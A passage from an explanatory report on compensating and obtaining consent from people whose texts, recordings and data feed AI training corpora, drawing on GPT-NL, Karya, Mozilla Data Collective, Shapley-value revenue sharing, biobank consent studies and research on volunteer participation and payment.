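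GPT-NL's developers could not pay for the archives in advance. In a slide presentation, they put the cost at millions of euros and instead offered contributors 50% of net licence revenue, to be divided among them. If the model brought in €100,000 after costs, contributors would get €50,000, or less than €1,700 for each of 30 titles. In February 2026 the model was still in a pilot phase with five public-sector customers, so there was unlikely to be much revenue to divide.

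There may never be much revenue to share. Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026) compares GPT-NL's early test results with those of Apertus, a Swiss model whose developers also used web pages, except those whose owners had objected. A smaller version of Apertus, with no special focus on Dutch, did better on all four Dutch tests. On factual knowledge, GPT-NL scored barely above random guessing. Open Future acknowledges that this was not a controlled experiment, since Apertus also had a larger corpus and GPT-NL's developers had not finished training. But the comparison suggests that a developer who uses only licensed data may build a model that sells too poorly to pay the people who licensed the data.

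It is also unclear whether the journalists who wrote the articles will get any of the publishers' half. They could end up in much the same position as Reddit's users, except that the journalists received a salary.

Open Future would replace such contracts with a levy. Every company that sells services based on models trained on publicly available information would have to pay a share of its revenue into a fund. The fund would support authors and publishers, and also libraries, public-interest media and open projects that have nobody to negotiate for them. The design is close to the Cali Fund's, except that payment would be mandatory, and it would reach the companies that earn the most.

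In return, authors would lose the right to refuse. Open Future describes the change as giving up copyright as a right to say no and rebuilding it as a right to be paid. Rightholders have so far opposed the idea. The levy would do nothing for Sabrina, the reluctant moderator, who wanted to keep her community's discussions out of AI training altogether. It makes most sense for text that developers have already copied, where refusal has little practical effect. Ingrid's letters are still in a drawer, so she can still refuse, and the levy would take that choice away.

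### A marketplace where uploaders set the price

An organisation that charges $1,000 for its recordings on Mozilla Data Collective keeps the full $1,000, and the buyer pays the platform another 5%, or $50. By May 2026, more than 190 organisations had uploaded over 600 datasets in more than 300 languages, according to the Mozilla Foundation (2026). Uploaders can also require anyone who wants their data to explain how they would use it, and release it only to those they approve.

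These terms are generous, but no one is yet known to have earned money from them. The collective announced at its launch in November 2025 that communities could set a fee. In May 2026 the payment function was due "soon", and in June it was still "forthcoming", as SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI’s data economy around trust* (2026) reports. Lewis-Jong has also acknowledged that there is not yet a way to enforce each uploader's special terms.

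The fee goes to the uploader, who may not be the contributor. A university that recorded 500 speakers could pass the money on, spend it on more recordings or keep it, and the speakers would have to rely on whatever it had promised them. The platform also has to cover its own costs, and with its 5% share of sales, it needs $20 million of sales for every $1 million it spends. For now it can draw on up to $10 million from the Mozilla Foundation, half of which the foundation had already spent by May.

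### Wages first, royalties later

Karya, an Indian company, pays people when they record speech, transcribe it or judge chatbot answers on their phones. Most are young women with no formal job. NDTV gives the rate as $5 an hour, up to 20 times the local minimum wage. Workers get a 50% bonus once their recordings pass a quality check, according to The Borgen Project's *Karya*.

Karya's workers are also supposed to earn royalties. In an interview for Storyboard18's *Workers in rural India are receiving 20 times their minimum wage*, the company said that workers keep ownership of the data and clients receive it under a Karya Public License. If Karya builds a Marathi dataset for Microsoft and later sells it to Google, the people who recorded it get paid again.

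By July 2026 Karya had distributed $4.42 million in wages and registered more than 200,000 workers. That averages about $22 for everyone who ever signed up, or less than five hours' work at $5 an hour, but earnings vary widely. The workers whom Karya profiles on its website have earned between $535 and $2,762. One used the money for semester fees and a better phone, and another supported her family while her husband was out of work. Karya estimates that it raised its workers' annual income by 25.8% on average in the last financial year, measured against incomes that the workers reported themselves.

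Karya's impact figures include wages but not royalties, so we can't tell how much resale has earned workers. Resale can't earn them anything if companies can download the dataset for free. Nearly 48,000 people contributed to one such dataset, Project Vaani, a very large collection of Indian dialects that Karya and its partners decided to open to everyone. A steward therefore has to choose between opening a dataset and paying royalties on sales, unless it charges for something else, as Wikimedia Enterprise does.

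A worker with little money has good reason to prefer wages. She gets them whether or not the dataset sells, while a royalty exposes her to a business risk she knows nothing about. The larger sums known to have reached contributors came from wages and from the compulsory rooibos levy. Karya also runs a training programme, Karya Learn, that prepares workers for harder and better-paid tasks. This may matter more to them than royalties from resale, because the main difference between the company's top earners and the rest is that the top earners have had continuous work and moved on to such tasks.

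### How to divide what a corpus earns

If a corpus earns money, an equal split is simple, but it ignores that some contributions are much more useful than others. Jia and colleagues suggest using the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory. It pays each contributor the average of what she adds to the total, taken over all the orders in which the contributors could have joined.

Imagine three groups of speakers who offer recordings to a company that makes dictation software. Groups A and B speak in nearly the same way, so their recordings overlap. Group C speaks a small, distinct dialect. Write v(A) for what the software would earn, in thousands of dollars, if the company trained it on A's recordings alone, v(AB) for A and B together, and so on:

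- v(A) = v(B) = 40 and v(C) = 10
- v(AB) = 45, because B's recordings teach the software little that A's have not
- v(AC) = v(BC) = 60, because some customers will buy the software only if it handles both dialects
- v(ABC) = 70

The three groups can join in six orders. If A joins first, it adds 40. If B joins next, it adds only 5, since the total rises from 40 to 45. C then adds 25, which brings the total to 70. The other rows work the same way.

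| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40 | 5 | 25 |
| A, C, B | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| B, A, C | 5 | 40 | 25 |
| B, C, A | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| C, A, B | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| **Average** | **25.8** | **25.8** | **18.3** |

So A and B get $25,800 each and C gets $18,300. Before rounding, the shares add up to the full $70,000, as they always do under this rule. If the company divided the money in proportion to what each group could earn alone, C would get only $7,800, because this method doesn't count how much C improves the others' recordings. If the company paid each group the amount it would lose without that group, A and B would get $10,000 each, C would get $25,000, and the remaining $25,000 would not be paid out.

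The rule describes a fair division, but a company is free to offer less. Once it has recordings from A and C, B's are worth only 10 to it, and likewise for A's once it has B's and C's. It can therefore make A and B compete on price until one of them accepts very little. Jia and colleagues call this a race to the bottom and expect it wherever many people can supply similar data. If A and B bargained together and refused, the company would earn 10 from C alone instead of 70, so their joint consent would be worth up to 60. This is the main economic reason for contributors to form a union or cooperative, and it matters most to people whose data is ordinary.

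A dishonest contributor can also exploit the rule. If A uploads the same recordings again under a second name and nobody notices, A collects a total of 30.8 instead of 25.8, and B's share falls to 19.6. A steward would have to look for duplicates before paying anyone.

The values are also hard to work out, because doing so requires knowing what the software would earn with every possible combination of contributors. Three groups give seven combinations, ten give about a thousand, and thirty give about a billion. Jia and colleagues propose estimating the values by training small models on samples of the data, but they have not built such a system and say it is an open question how well the estimates would carry over to other kinds of data and more complex tasks. The values would also depend on the buyer. C's dialect might be worth a lot to a regional hospital and nothing to a company that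 sells only in the capital.

### A million small payments

With a million contributors, even a perfect rule for dividing the money would produce tiny payments. If a million people shared the $70,000 equally, each would get seven cents, probably less than the cost of sending it. A yearly sum the size of the rooibos levy would come to 70 cents each. Reddit's $203 million would come to about $2 each if a hundred million people had written the posts.

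For large groups, then, a share of the returns can hardly mean a payment to each person. The same money can do much more if it is pooled. At Karya's rate, $700,000 would pay for 140,000 hours of recording, transcribing and checking. It could also pay to host a free dictation tool in the contributors' own language, which each of them might use every day.

Paying people individually can make sense in small groups. If 500 people made C's recordings, an equal split of its $18,300 would give each of them about $37, which is worth sending. If a million people made A's, each would get less than three cents. A steward could therefore estimate shares for a handful of dialects or communities, where the sums are manageable, and let each group decide whether to pay its members or put the money into a common fund. A group that chose a fund would still need to check who is able to get money from it. The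 Khoi trust that receives half of the rooibos levy planned to fund only communities that submit a formal business plan, which is a sensible protection against waste but favours people who know how to write one.

Reddit's writers have no such group to decide for them. Open Future's levy would be the nearest thing they have to a common fund, and part of it would go to open projects that anyone can use. Someone who asked the forum about her knee in 2014 would get no money, but she might well prefer a better free encyclopedia to a two-dollar payment.

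## Does the form of consent change who agrees and who stays?

Defenders of broad consent expect repeated requests for consent to drive people away. Supporters of dynamic consent expect people to join more readily and stay longer if they keep some control. Nearly all the evidence comes from medicine, and it needs careful reading because people often answer a survey one way, act differently when given a consent form, and then never look at the form again.

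### What people say they want

In June 2014, 1,599 Americans read about an imaginary biobank and rated five ways of asking for consent. *Understanding the Public's Reservations about Broad Consent and Study-By-Study Consent for Donations* (De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2016) reports that 44% found blanket consent, the survey's term for broad consent, unacceptable, and 43% found study-by-study consent unacceptable. More people called study-by-study consent the worst of the five (45%) than blanket consent (38%). Fewer people objected to the compromises between the two, though 28% to 35% still found each of those unacceptable.

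The researchers also asked people whether they would give blanket consent, and then whether they still would "even if" scientists might use their sample in a particular way. GEN's *Highlighting Moral Concerns May Reduce Biobank Donations* reports that 68% were willing at first. This fell to 49.5% if the research might make abortion safer, and to 55.2% if a company might develop products from it. People with more objections were more likely to call blanket consent the worst option, whatever the objections were about.

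So some people accept a broad purpose only because they haven't thought of the uses they would dislike. This supports the demand for consent forms that name disputed uses. The size of the drop in acceptance is less certain, because an "even if" question encourages people to object. A line about abortion research in a real form might put off fewer of them.

Preferences also vary from survey to survey. In a national Swiss survey, *Public preferences towards data management and governance in Swiss biobanks*, 39% wanted to be asked for consent for each new project, and 18% wanted to be asked just once. A review, *Research participants' perceptions and views on consent for biobank research*, notes that the number of options offered influences what people choose.

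A bigger problem is that people who answer surveys are unusually willing to consent. Lausanne University Hospital in Switzerland enclosed a questionnaire with the consent forms it posted to 13,798 patients in the spring of 2022. Of those who returned it, 70% said they had agreed, or would agree, to research use of their data and samples. Allenbach, Kramer and colleagues found in *General consent* that 34% of patients asked in that period had actually agreed. Fewer than one patient in five had sent back a usable questionnaire, and someone who fills in a questionnaire is more likely to fill in the consent form too.

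### From the bedside to the letterbox

The same hospital provides some of the best evidence on how the way patients are asked affects whether they agree. It has used broad consent since 2013 but has changed how it asks for it. At first, trained recruiters spoke to most patients in person, at the bedside or at an outpatient visit. They asked for a blood sample, access to medical records and permission to sequence the patient's whole genome. Between 2013 and 2015, 79% of 25,721 patients agreed (Bochud, Currat and colleagues, 2017, *High participation rate among 25 721 patients with broad age range*). In 2017 the hospital began sending patients the information by post instead and set up a telephone hotline for questions (Barazzetti, Bosisio and colleagues, 2020, *Broad consent in practice*).

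The table gives approximate results per 100 patients. The first row shows 76 rather than 79 because it includes patients who were still undecided when Bochud and colleagues did their count.

| How the hospital asked | Agreed | Agreed only if made anonymous | Refused | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly in person, 2013–2015 | 76 | 5 | 15 | 4 |
| One letter, January 2018 to April 2020 | 32 | – | 7 | 61 |
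| Letter and reminder, from May 2020 | 42 | – | 13 | 45 |

Most of the fall in agreement came from people who never answered. Roughly four in five of those who answered a letter agreed, a similar share to those asked at the bedside.

Allenbach and colleagues reach a similar result from the records of 178,223 patients, after allowing for differences such as age, nationality and type of visit. The odds of an answer (the number who answer divided by the number who don't) were 0.12 times as high with a letter sent before the visit as with a conversation with a recruiter. If 90 patients in 100 answered a recruiter, about 52 would answer the letter. But among patients who answered, the letter hardly changed the odds of a yes (0.92 times). Doctors, nurses and office staff on the wards got answers more often than the specialist recruiters did, and the patients who answered them were more likely to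 say yes.

For every 100 patients, the reminder brought in about ten more agreements and six more refusals. People who need a second letter therefore seem less willing than those who answer the first. An archive that stopped after one letter would have fewer contributors and underestimate how many people object.

None of this was an experiment. The recruiters worked in selected wards, the letters later went to nearly all adult patients, and the reminder coincided with the pandemic. Still, these differences can't easily explain a gap as large as that between 76 and 32, especially as the recruiters were also asking for blood.

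More agreement doesn't necessarily mean better consent. Barazzetti and colleagues interviewed 22 patients whom the hospital had asked for consent, most of them in person. Some who had agreed didn't remember that their permission also covered future hospital stays, and others didn't realise that researchers could see their medical records. Recruiters said that many patients welcomed a chat as a break from the boredom of being in hospital. One man refused partly because he thought his recruiter, though kind, lacked the competence to answer his questions. These patients were judging the recruiter as well as the biobank, which they couldn't have done from a letter.

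In the hospital's questionnaire, 73% of respondents said that printed material, a website and a hotline were enough, although this method produced the fewest answers.

### A video in the waiting room

The University of California's EngageUC project, which UCSF (2012) announced as a three-year effort across the university's medical campuses, was to include a randomised trial of ways to obtain consent. Results of such a trial do not seem to have been published. *Community recommendations on biobank governance* (Dry, Garrett and colleagues, 2017) does report a community deliberation under the name "Consent Trial". Members of the public wanted plain language, a trustworthy source, little stress and a chance to ask questions.

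The university's Los Angeles campus (UCLA) used this advice to make a short cartoon that patients watched on a tablet while they waited. Patients could then let researchers use their leftover samples, also give an extra tube of blood, or decline. About 90% of the 173 patients in a pilot agreed, but only 65.5% did when UCLA extended the method to 40,144 patients, as Lajonchere, Naeim and colleagues (2021) report in *An Integrated, Scalable, Electronic Video Consent Process to Power Precision Health Research*. The pilot used a convenience sample and had study staff at hand, so an archive planning a corpus should be wary of relying on the agreement rate from its own pilot.

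Patients waiting for an operation agreed most often (73%), and those waiting for a blood test least often (53%), though both groups saw the video. Surgical patients had up to an hour to wait, were often sicker, and had more contact with staff. Any of these could explain the difference.

Several trials have tested the materials themselves, with mixed results.

- In a randomised trial, one clinic showed patients an educational video on some days and gave them only printed material on others. On video days 53% agreed to donate leftover samples, against 41% on the other days.
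- At a Californian breast clinic, patients who got a simplified form donated more often than earlier patients who got the standard one, according to *Standard Versus Simplified Consent Materials for Biobank Participation* (2017). They also answered slightly more questions about the biobank correctly.
- Gouda, Glover and colleagues (2026), in *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension*, randomly gave 1,535 people text alone or text with a video of a doctor, a patient or a cartoon. Consent rates ranged from 53% to 62%, with no reliable difference between any of the videos and plain text.

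Everyone in the largest of these trials, by Gouda and colleagues, had already started an online consent process, so a video may have more effect on patients who came to the clinic for something else. Participants in all four groups understood the study about equally well, but only those who agreed took the comprehension test.

The form of consent can affect who agrees as well as how many. *Communicating With Diverse Patients About Participating in a Biobank* (2022) compared electronic and face-to-face consent in a randomised study. Face-to-face conversations seemed to help enrol Hispanic and poorer patients. At UCLA, Black patients' odds of agreeing were about half those of white patients. If 70% of white patients agreed, about 55% of otherwise similar Black patients would.

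Part of the gap in consent between ethnic groups exists before anyone sees a form. *Biobanking knowledge and donation willingness among musculoskeletal patients in England*, a survey that only asked patients what they would be willing to give, found that Black and Asian respondents were much less willing than white respondents. A friendlier consent video is unlikely to remove a difference that large.

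### When people do nothing

Most people in Lausanne who got a single letter didn't reply, so whether silence kept them out (opt-in) or left them in (opt-out) mattered more than the wording of the letter. (Swiss law has an exception that sometimes lets researchers use data from people who never answered, which patients found hard to understand.)

de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues (2023) reviewed 15 studies of consent to reuse health records in *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures for the Reuse of Routinely Recorded Health*. On average 84% of people agreed under opt-in, while 96.8% stayed in under opt-out. These averages are a poor guide to the effect of the default, because only one study supplied the opt-out figure and the opt-in studies differed widely in whom they asked and how.

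Another study used both opt-in and opt-out consent. Researchers in South Australia wanted to link children's vaccination records to hospital records to look for side effects, and they asked parents of babies born at one hospital over three months in 2009. Only 21% of parents agreed under opt-in, while 95.6% stayed in under opt-out.

If the two groups of parents were alike, about 21% cared enough to say yes, about 4% cared enough to say no, and the remaining three-quarters accepted whichever default the researchers had set. Someone who wants the data can call the 95.6% "consent", and an opponent can say that 79% "did not agree", but both figures consist mostly of parents who gave no answer, so neither measures how many approved.

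A chatbot company that wants to train on its users' conversations faces the same choice of default. If it had a million users who behaved like these parents, it would get conversations from 210,000 of them with training off by default, and from 956,000 with it on. In the second case, the company could truthfully say that fewer than 5% had objected. Chatbot users might well behave differently, since a private conversation is more revealing than a vaccination record, but a low opt-out rate would still be weak evidence that the rest were happy to share their conversations.

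A fairer way to find out is to make people choose, with neither answer preselected. UCLA did roughly this, and about a third of its patients declined, many times the share of Australian parents who opted out. The people and the requests were different, so the default can't explain the whole gap, but it suggests that opt-out rates can hide a good deal of reluctance.

Opt-in can also make data less representative. De Man and colleagues found that the people who agreed were more often men, and had more education and higher incomes, than the people researchers had asked. The Dutch code of conduct for health research lets researchers use data without consent if asking would produce a response too low or too skewed to correct, provided that the research is in the public interest and the patient hasn't objected. A developer could make the same argument about a corpus in which poorer speakers were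 missing. But accepting that argument would give developers a reason to make consent forms hard to complete, since a poor response would strengthen their case for not asking.

### Who goes back to change an answer

Australian Genomics, a national research programme, built a dynamic consent website called CTRL. It let participants choose which kinds of organisation could use their data, and for what research. *'CTRL'* (Haas, Teare and colleagues, 2021) describes the website's design. The programme then offered the website as an optional extra to people who had already joined a study of inherited heart conditions.

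*Evaluation of CTRL* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2023) reports that 91 of 600 participants registered for the site. Of the 226 people to whom staff had offered it in person, 29% refused outright, and more than half agreed to receive an email about it but didn't sign up. Among registered users whose visits the researchers could track, 78% logged in only once. Nobody went back and changed a choice between March 2020 and July 2022.

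On their first visit, about 82% of users let universities use their data and samples, 80% let non-profit organisations, 70% government and 45% companies. These were real decisions, so they are better evidence than a survey would be of how people distinguish between recipients. The other 55% didn't necessarily refuse companies, because users could also answer "not sure", which was the default.

Nearly two-thirds of users asked to be told each time the programme shared their information. The programme has since emailed 50 of them, and none logged back in. They may have been satisfied or may not have read the email. Haas and colleagues see no sign of "consent fatigue", or weariness from too many messages and decisions. However, the people most tired of forms would probably be among the 500 or so who never registered.

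These results match those from CHRIS, where only 22 of more than 13,000 participants changed a choice. Such a low number does not necessarily mean that people's preferences are stable or that nobody needs a website for changing their choices.

A survey of donors to a large DNA biobank casts doubt on this. When they enrolled, the donors had said whether their relatives could have access to their samples after their death. Researchers later asked them again, and 1,164 people, or 72% of those approached, replied. Forty percent gave a different answer, and nearly all of these (94%) had restricted access at first but were now comfortable with wider access.

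So people may change their minds without visiting a website to say so. Donors who misunderstood the question or answered carelessly could explain some of the mismatch, but random mistakes would be less likely to run so strongly in one direction. The survey covers one question about relatives, and donors might change their minds in the other direction about commercial use.

This makes a dynamic consent website less useful to an archive than asking people directly every few years. If Ingrid had barred companies from using her letters at the start, she might later be willing to allow it, but she would be unlikely to log in and say so. An archive that waited for her to log in would lose material she no longer minded sharing. If she had instead become less willing to share, the archive would keep using letters she wanted back.

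Low withdrawal rates should be interpreted with the same caution. Patients in Lausanne gave broad consent and had no website to manage it, yet only 30 of the 25,721 revoked their consent in the first three years. Few people leave under any of these designs, partly because staying requires no action, even for those who had to opt in. None of these studies randomly assigned people to broad or dynamic consent and then compared how many were still willing to take part years later, so the claim that giving people control makes them more likely to stay remains untested.

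### Comparisons still to make for a training corpus

Nobody appears to have run even the simplest of these comparisons for a training corpus. Developers who want to know whether people would give letters, recordings or conversations have to rely on medical studies, which probably overestimate people's willingness. Several of the Lausanne patients saw their consent as a way to give something back to the hospital for its care, and few people feel that kind of obligation to a software company.

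An archive could run the missing trial fairly cheaply by inviting 6,400 people to give family letters and randomly offering each of them broad, tiered, CHRIS-style or study-by-study consent. Everyone would get the same covering letter and reminder. With 1,600 people in each group, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 55% agreement in any two groups. The archive should count refusals separately from silence and record who is missing from each group. Three years later, it should ask everyone whether they still agree, rather than just count withdrawals.

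The archive couldn't test an opt-out system this way, because Ingrid has to take her letters out of the drawer before anyone can use them. A forum or chatbot company could test one by randomly showing users a training switch that starts on, a switch that starts off, or a question they must answer, and publishing the results. Some months later, it could also ask a sample of each group whether they knew their setting. If many in the first group didn't know the switch was on, the company would have to stop saying they had agreed.

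## Who volunteers, why they stay, and what payment does

Most people who are asked to contribute to an archive will not take part, however carefully the archive words its request. UK Biobank posted invitations to 9,238,453 people, and 503,317 of them (5.45%) joined. The low rate matters more because the people who joined differed from those who didn't.

### Who joins a health study

In *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants*, Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues (2017) compared the volunteers with the other people UK Biobank had invited and with national survey data. Women joined more often than men (6.4% against 5.1%). People over 60 joined three times as often as those in their early forties, and 8.3% of people in the least deprived areas joined, against 3.1% in the most deprived. The volunteers also smoked less. Between the ages of 70 and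 74, the death rate was 46% lower among male participants than among men in general, and 56% lower among female participants than among women in general. Part of that gap probably exists because seriously ill people rarely go to an assessment centre.

Fry and colleagues argue that scientists can still use such a group to study relationships such as the one between smoking and cancer. That is often true, but volunteering can distort relationships too. In the UK census, older people report worse health than younger people. Among UK Biobank's volunteers, the pattern is slightly reversed, as van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024) show in *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*. A likely reason is that healthy retired people had time to join while unwell ones stayed at home.

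Van Alten and colleagues corrected for this by weighting. If a certain kind of person makes up 10% of the population but only 5% of the volunteers, each of those volunteers counts twice. In one set of relationships they tested, weights based on traits such as age, education and home ownership removed about 87% of the bias on average. But uneven weights lose information, so after weighting, UK Biobank's half a million volunteers provide only about as much information as a random sample of 157,000.

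A steward can copy this method only if it knows details about its contributors that a census also records. Most English speakers on Common Voice don't give their age or gender, so nobody could weight their recordings this way. Weighting also can't make up for people who are missing altogether.

Our Future Health, the newer British study, tried to avoid the problem by recruiting first in poorer areas and among ethnic minorities. Straub, Benonisdottir and colleagues (2026), in *Phenomic profiles and disease patterns of 1.9 million participants*, found that it had partly succeeded. Its volunteers resemble the population more closely than UK Biobank's do in several respects, and it has data on more than 40,000 young adults of Asian background. But the most deprived fifth of the population supplies only 13% of participants, and all but one of the minority ethnic groups are under-represented.

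Fewer of these volunteers smoke, but more report depression or anxiety than people in national surveys. Straub and colleagues suggest that long waits for NHS treatment may have attracted people with unmet medical needs. If so, who joins depends partly on what a project offers, in this case health measurements and possible feedback on disease risks.

Some of the imbalance arises after people agree to take part. To become full participants in Our Future Health, they must complete a questionnaire of about 35 minutes and give a usable blood sample. Recruitment figures in *Cohort Profile* (Cook, Adams and colleagues, 2025) imply that 63% of consenting people from the least deprived areas had done both by June 2025, compared with 48% of those from the most deprived. The figure was 43% for people under 30 and 69% for those in their sixties. Some of the others may have been waiting for an appointment.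 Even so, a project that counts everyone who agrees as a contributor will overestimate how varied its contributors are.

### Who works for nothing online

In Galaxy Zoo, a well-known citizen science project, members of the public volunteer to classify the shapes of galaxies in telescope images. Raddick, Bracey and colleagues (2013) surveyed these volunteers and analysed nearly 11,000 replies. About 82% of respondents were men, the mean age was 43, and two-thirds lived in the United States or Britain. Six of the 2,849 American respondents aged 25 or over had not finished high school, whereas a random sample of American internet users of that size would have included about 200.

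The subject explains some of this. Subscribers to the astronomy magazine *Sky & Telescope* were 95% male, so Galaxy Zoo may have drawn more women than astronomy usually does. But anyone with a web browser could take part, and this open access still did not attract all groups equally.

OpenAssistant used volunteers to create chatbot training data, roughly as Galaxy Zoo used them to help with astronomy. In 2023 its organisers published 161,443 messages in 35 languages. More than 13,500 volunteers had written questions, written answers as if they were the chatbot, and rated and ranked each other's work. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that 89% of survey respondents were men, with a median age of 26. English dominated because the project began among English-speaking programmers. Spanish came second because well-known figures in Spanish-language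 machine learning publicised the project. Publicity can therefore change the make-up of a volunteer corpus more than its rules do.

Surveys of volunteers can mislead because the people who reply may differ from those who don't. Only about 6.3% of Galaxy Zoo's members replied to its survey, and OpenAssistant's 270 replies, which came through its chat server, represent about 2% of its contributors. Hill and Shaw (2013), in *The Wikipedia Gender Gap Revisited*, tried to correct for this in a large survey of Wikipedia's editors. Women who edited had been less likely to answer, so they estimated that women made up 16.1% of editors, up from 12.7% in the raw replies. The corrected figure still leaves about five men for every woman, but it shows that a raw survey can be wrong by a quarter even when it gets the general picture right.

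### A few people do most of the work

The number of people who sign up is a poor guide to who makes a corpus. In *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications*, Sauermann and Franzoni followed 100,386 volunteers through the first 180 days of seven projects on Zooniverse, which hosts Galaxy Zoo and many similar projects. On average, 73% of volunteers never came back after their first day, and the remaining 27% did 85% of the work.

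Volunteer speech collections are just as uneven. In *Neyshekar* (2026), Amirivojdan, Nadiri and colleagues compared the Persian part of Common Voice with their own smaller Persian collection, also called Neyshekar. Nearly two-thirds of the Common Voice contributors recorded less than a minute of accepted speech, while the most active one recorded almost 23 hours. The table's fourth example comes from *Who will stay?* (2022), an analysis of a Zooniverse project on life on the Swedish sea floor.

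| Project | Contributors | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|
| Seven Zooniverse projects | 100,386 | The top 10% did 79% on average |
| Sea-floor project | 6,488 | The top 20 people made 19% of the annotations |
| Persian Common Voice | 4,338 | 27 people recorded half of the 373 hours |
| Neyshekar | 190 | 23 people recorded half of the 99 hours |

Amirivojdan and colleagues also calculated that about 70 equally active speakers would produce the same concentration as Persian Common Voice, and 46 the same as Neyshekar. Common Voice had 23 times as many contributors as Neyshekar, but only one and a half times as many speakers by this measure. The thousands of people who stopped within a minute could have supplied at most 46 hours in total.

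Contributions are even more concentrated in Pashto. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. Jahani and colleagues put it at 0.941 for accepted Pashto recordings, higher than for any of the seven Zooniverse projects (0.77 to 0.91). People in their twenties and thirties made 79% of the Pashto clips, and people over 60 made fewer than one in a thousand. The age figures are shares of clips, so they mostly describe a small number of very active speakers, and the thousands of others may be older or younger.

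In smaller languages, a project can depend on a single volunteer. Aya is a collection of questions and answers that volunteers wrote to teach language models to follow instructions in many languages. Half of its languages had 15 contributors or fewer, according to *Aya Dataset* (2024), and Sindhi had only one active contributor. Languages can also differ widely in how much each person contributes. In a 2024 version of Common Voice, 92,325 English speakers gave about two and a half minutes of speech each, while 1,131 Kinyarwanda speakers gave more than two hours each, according to *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets* (2025).

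Most of these collections would barely exist without their busiest volunteers. On Zooniverse, these volunteers also worked about 14% faster, apparently because they had practised. But a model learns more from people who contribute more, so a steward should publish how the work was divided as well as how many people took part.

### Why people come, and why some return

Raddick and colleagues asked Galaxy Zoo volunteers which of twelve possible motives mattered most to them. Nearly 40% chose contributing to original scientific research. An interest in astronomy came next, with 12%. Only 1.6% chose learning, and 16 people out of 10,532 chose meeting others with similar interests.

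Community may still matter to volunteers. People classify galaxies alone at a screen, and members who came to the survey through the project's forum rated community more highly. By contrast, volunteers in the campaigns that filled the Catalan and Pashto parts of Common Voice were helping their own language. The survey reached people still on the mailing list, so it can't explain why others left.

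Experiments are a better test of what changes behaviour. In Higgs Hunters, a physics project on Zooniverse, Jackson, Crowston and colleagues (2016) told volunteers when they were the first person to see an image, and participation rose. Lee and colleagues found that messages about learning, contributing or joining others worked better than direct appeals to altruism. *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort* (2019), a randomised trial on Zooniverse, found that even a small clarification of a task's scientific purpose changed how much effort people made. This may be partly because the clarification attracted different people, so a project's description could affect who contributes without anyone intending it.

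Asking people to write family letters for "AI research" would be too vague, even if consent weren't a concern. "Help a dictation tool understand older speakers in Kerry" describes a result people can picture, and the archive can later show them whether the tool works.

Recognition also helps keep volunteers. In *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, Gallus (2017) gave a purely honorary award to randomly selected promising newcomers on the German Wikipedia. The award showed new editors that somebody had noticed their work, and it raised the proportion who stayed active the next month by about 20%. Rejection appears to have the opposite effect. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2013) linked Wikipedia's loss of editors after 2007 partly to the rejection of newcomers' well-meant edits, often by automated tools. Speech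 projects also reject recordings, so they could lose volunteers in the same way, especially those who never learn what was wrong.

OpenAssistant used points and leaderboards. Volunteers earned more points for demanding tasks, and extra points when other people ranked their answers highly. More than 95% of survey respondents were glad they had contributed, although only 62% found the tasks enjoyable and 41% found them repetitive. Some people were therefore glad to have contributed even though they didn't enjoy the tasks. But the respondents were people still on the chat server, and volunteers who wrote one question, got bored and left probably didn't answer the survey.

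Volunteers also preferred some jobs to others. Writing an opening question was so popular that the organisers held a lottery to decide which questions went forward. Volunteers wrote far more questions than the project could use, and some 52,000 of the roughly 66,500 conversations in the published collection were single questions still waiting in the lottery.

Task size also affects what volunteers contribute. *Storm Crowds* (Barbosu and Gans, 2017) reports that after one Zooniverse project changed its format to require larger contributions, the average volunteer contributed less. However, people working without an account finished more complete contributions, and their quality was high. Small tasks suit a project collecting separate sentences, but one that needs whole conversations may do better with fewer, larger contributions, even if the total falls.

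Publicity attracts volunteers but doesn't keep them. Activity on the seven Zooniverse projects tended to decline, with occasional spikes, including one when *Time* magazine wrote about the planet-hunting project. Among volunteers who came back at least six times, the average gap between visits grew from about five days to eight. A steward that wants steady contributions has to keep recruiting while looking after the few volunteers who return.

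### Titmuss and the price of blood

If volunteers are few and unrepresentative, the obvious remedy is to pay people. The British social researcher Richard Titmuss made the classic argument against payment in *The Gift Relationship* (1970), which compared Britain, where people gave blood for free, with the United States, where many sold it.

Titmuss argued that paying for blood could leave a country with worse blood and perhaps less of it. Unlike someone who only wants to help, a donor who needs the money has a reason to hide an illness, and hospitals at the time had no reliable way to detect hepatitis in blood. He also thought that once blood had a price, people who had given it freely would feel that their gift meant less, and some would stop.

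The economist Kenneth Arrow objected that a market only adds an option, since someone who wants to give blood for free can still do so after her neighbour starts selling his. Supporters of Titmuss reply that the neighbour's sale affects her gift, because other people can no longer tell whether she came to help or to earn $50, and she may start to think of an hour at the clinic as badly paid work.

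Titmuss's comparison of two countries could not settle the matter because they also differed in their health systems, poverty and much else. Later researchers ran experiments.

In *Crowding Out in Blood Donation* (2008), Mellström and Johannesson invited students in Sweden to take a health check to become blood donors. Among women, 52% of those offered nothing agreed, compared with 30% of those offered 50 kronor (about $7) and 53% of those who could either keep the money or give it to charity. The offers made no reliable difference among men. This is the most direct support for Titmuss, but the study had only about 260 participants, split among three groups, and it measured willingness to become a donor rather than actual donations.

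In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) tested how payment affected pairs of school pupils in Israel who collected door to door for charity. Pairs who only heard a speech about the importance of the cause collected 239 shekels on average. Other pairs heard the speech and were also promised a percentage of what they collected, paid from separate funds. They averaged 154 shekels when promised 1% and 219 when promised 10%. The pupils therefore collected least when promised the small payment, and the larger payment brought collections close to the unpaid level but not above it.

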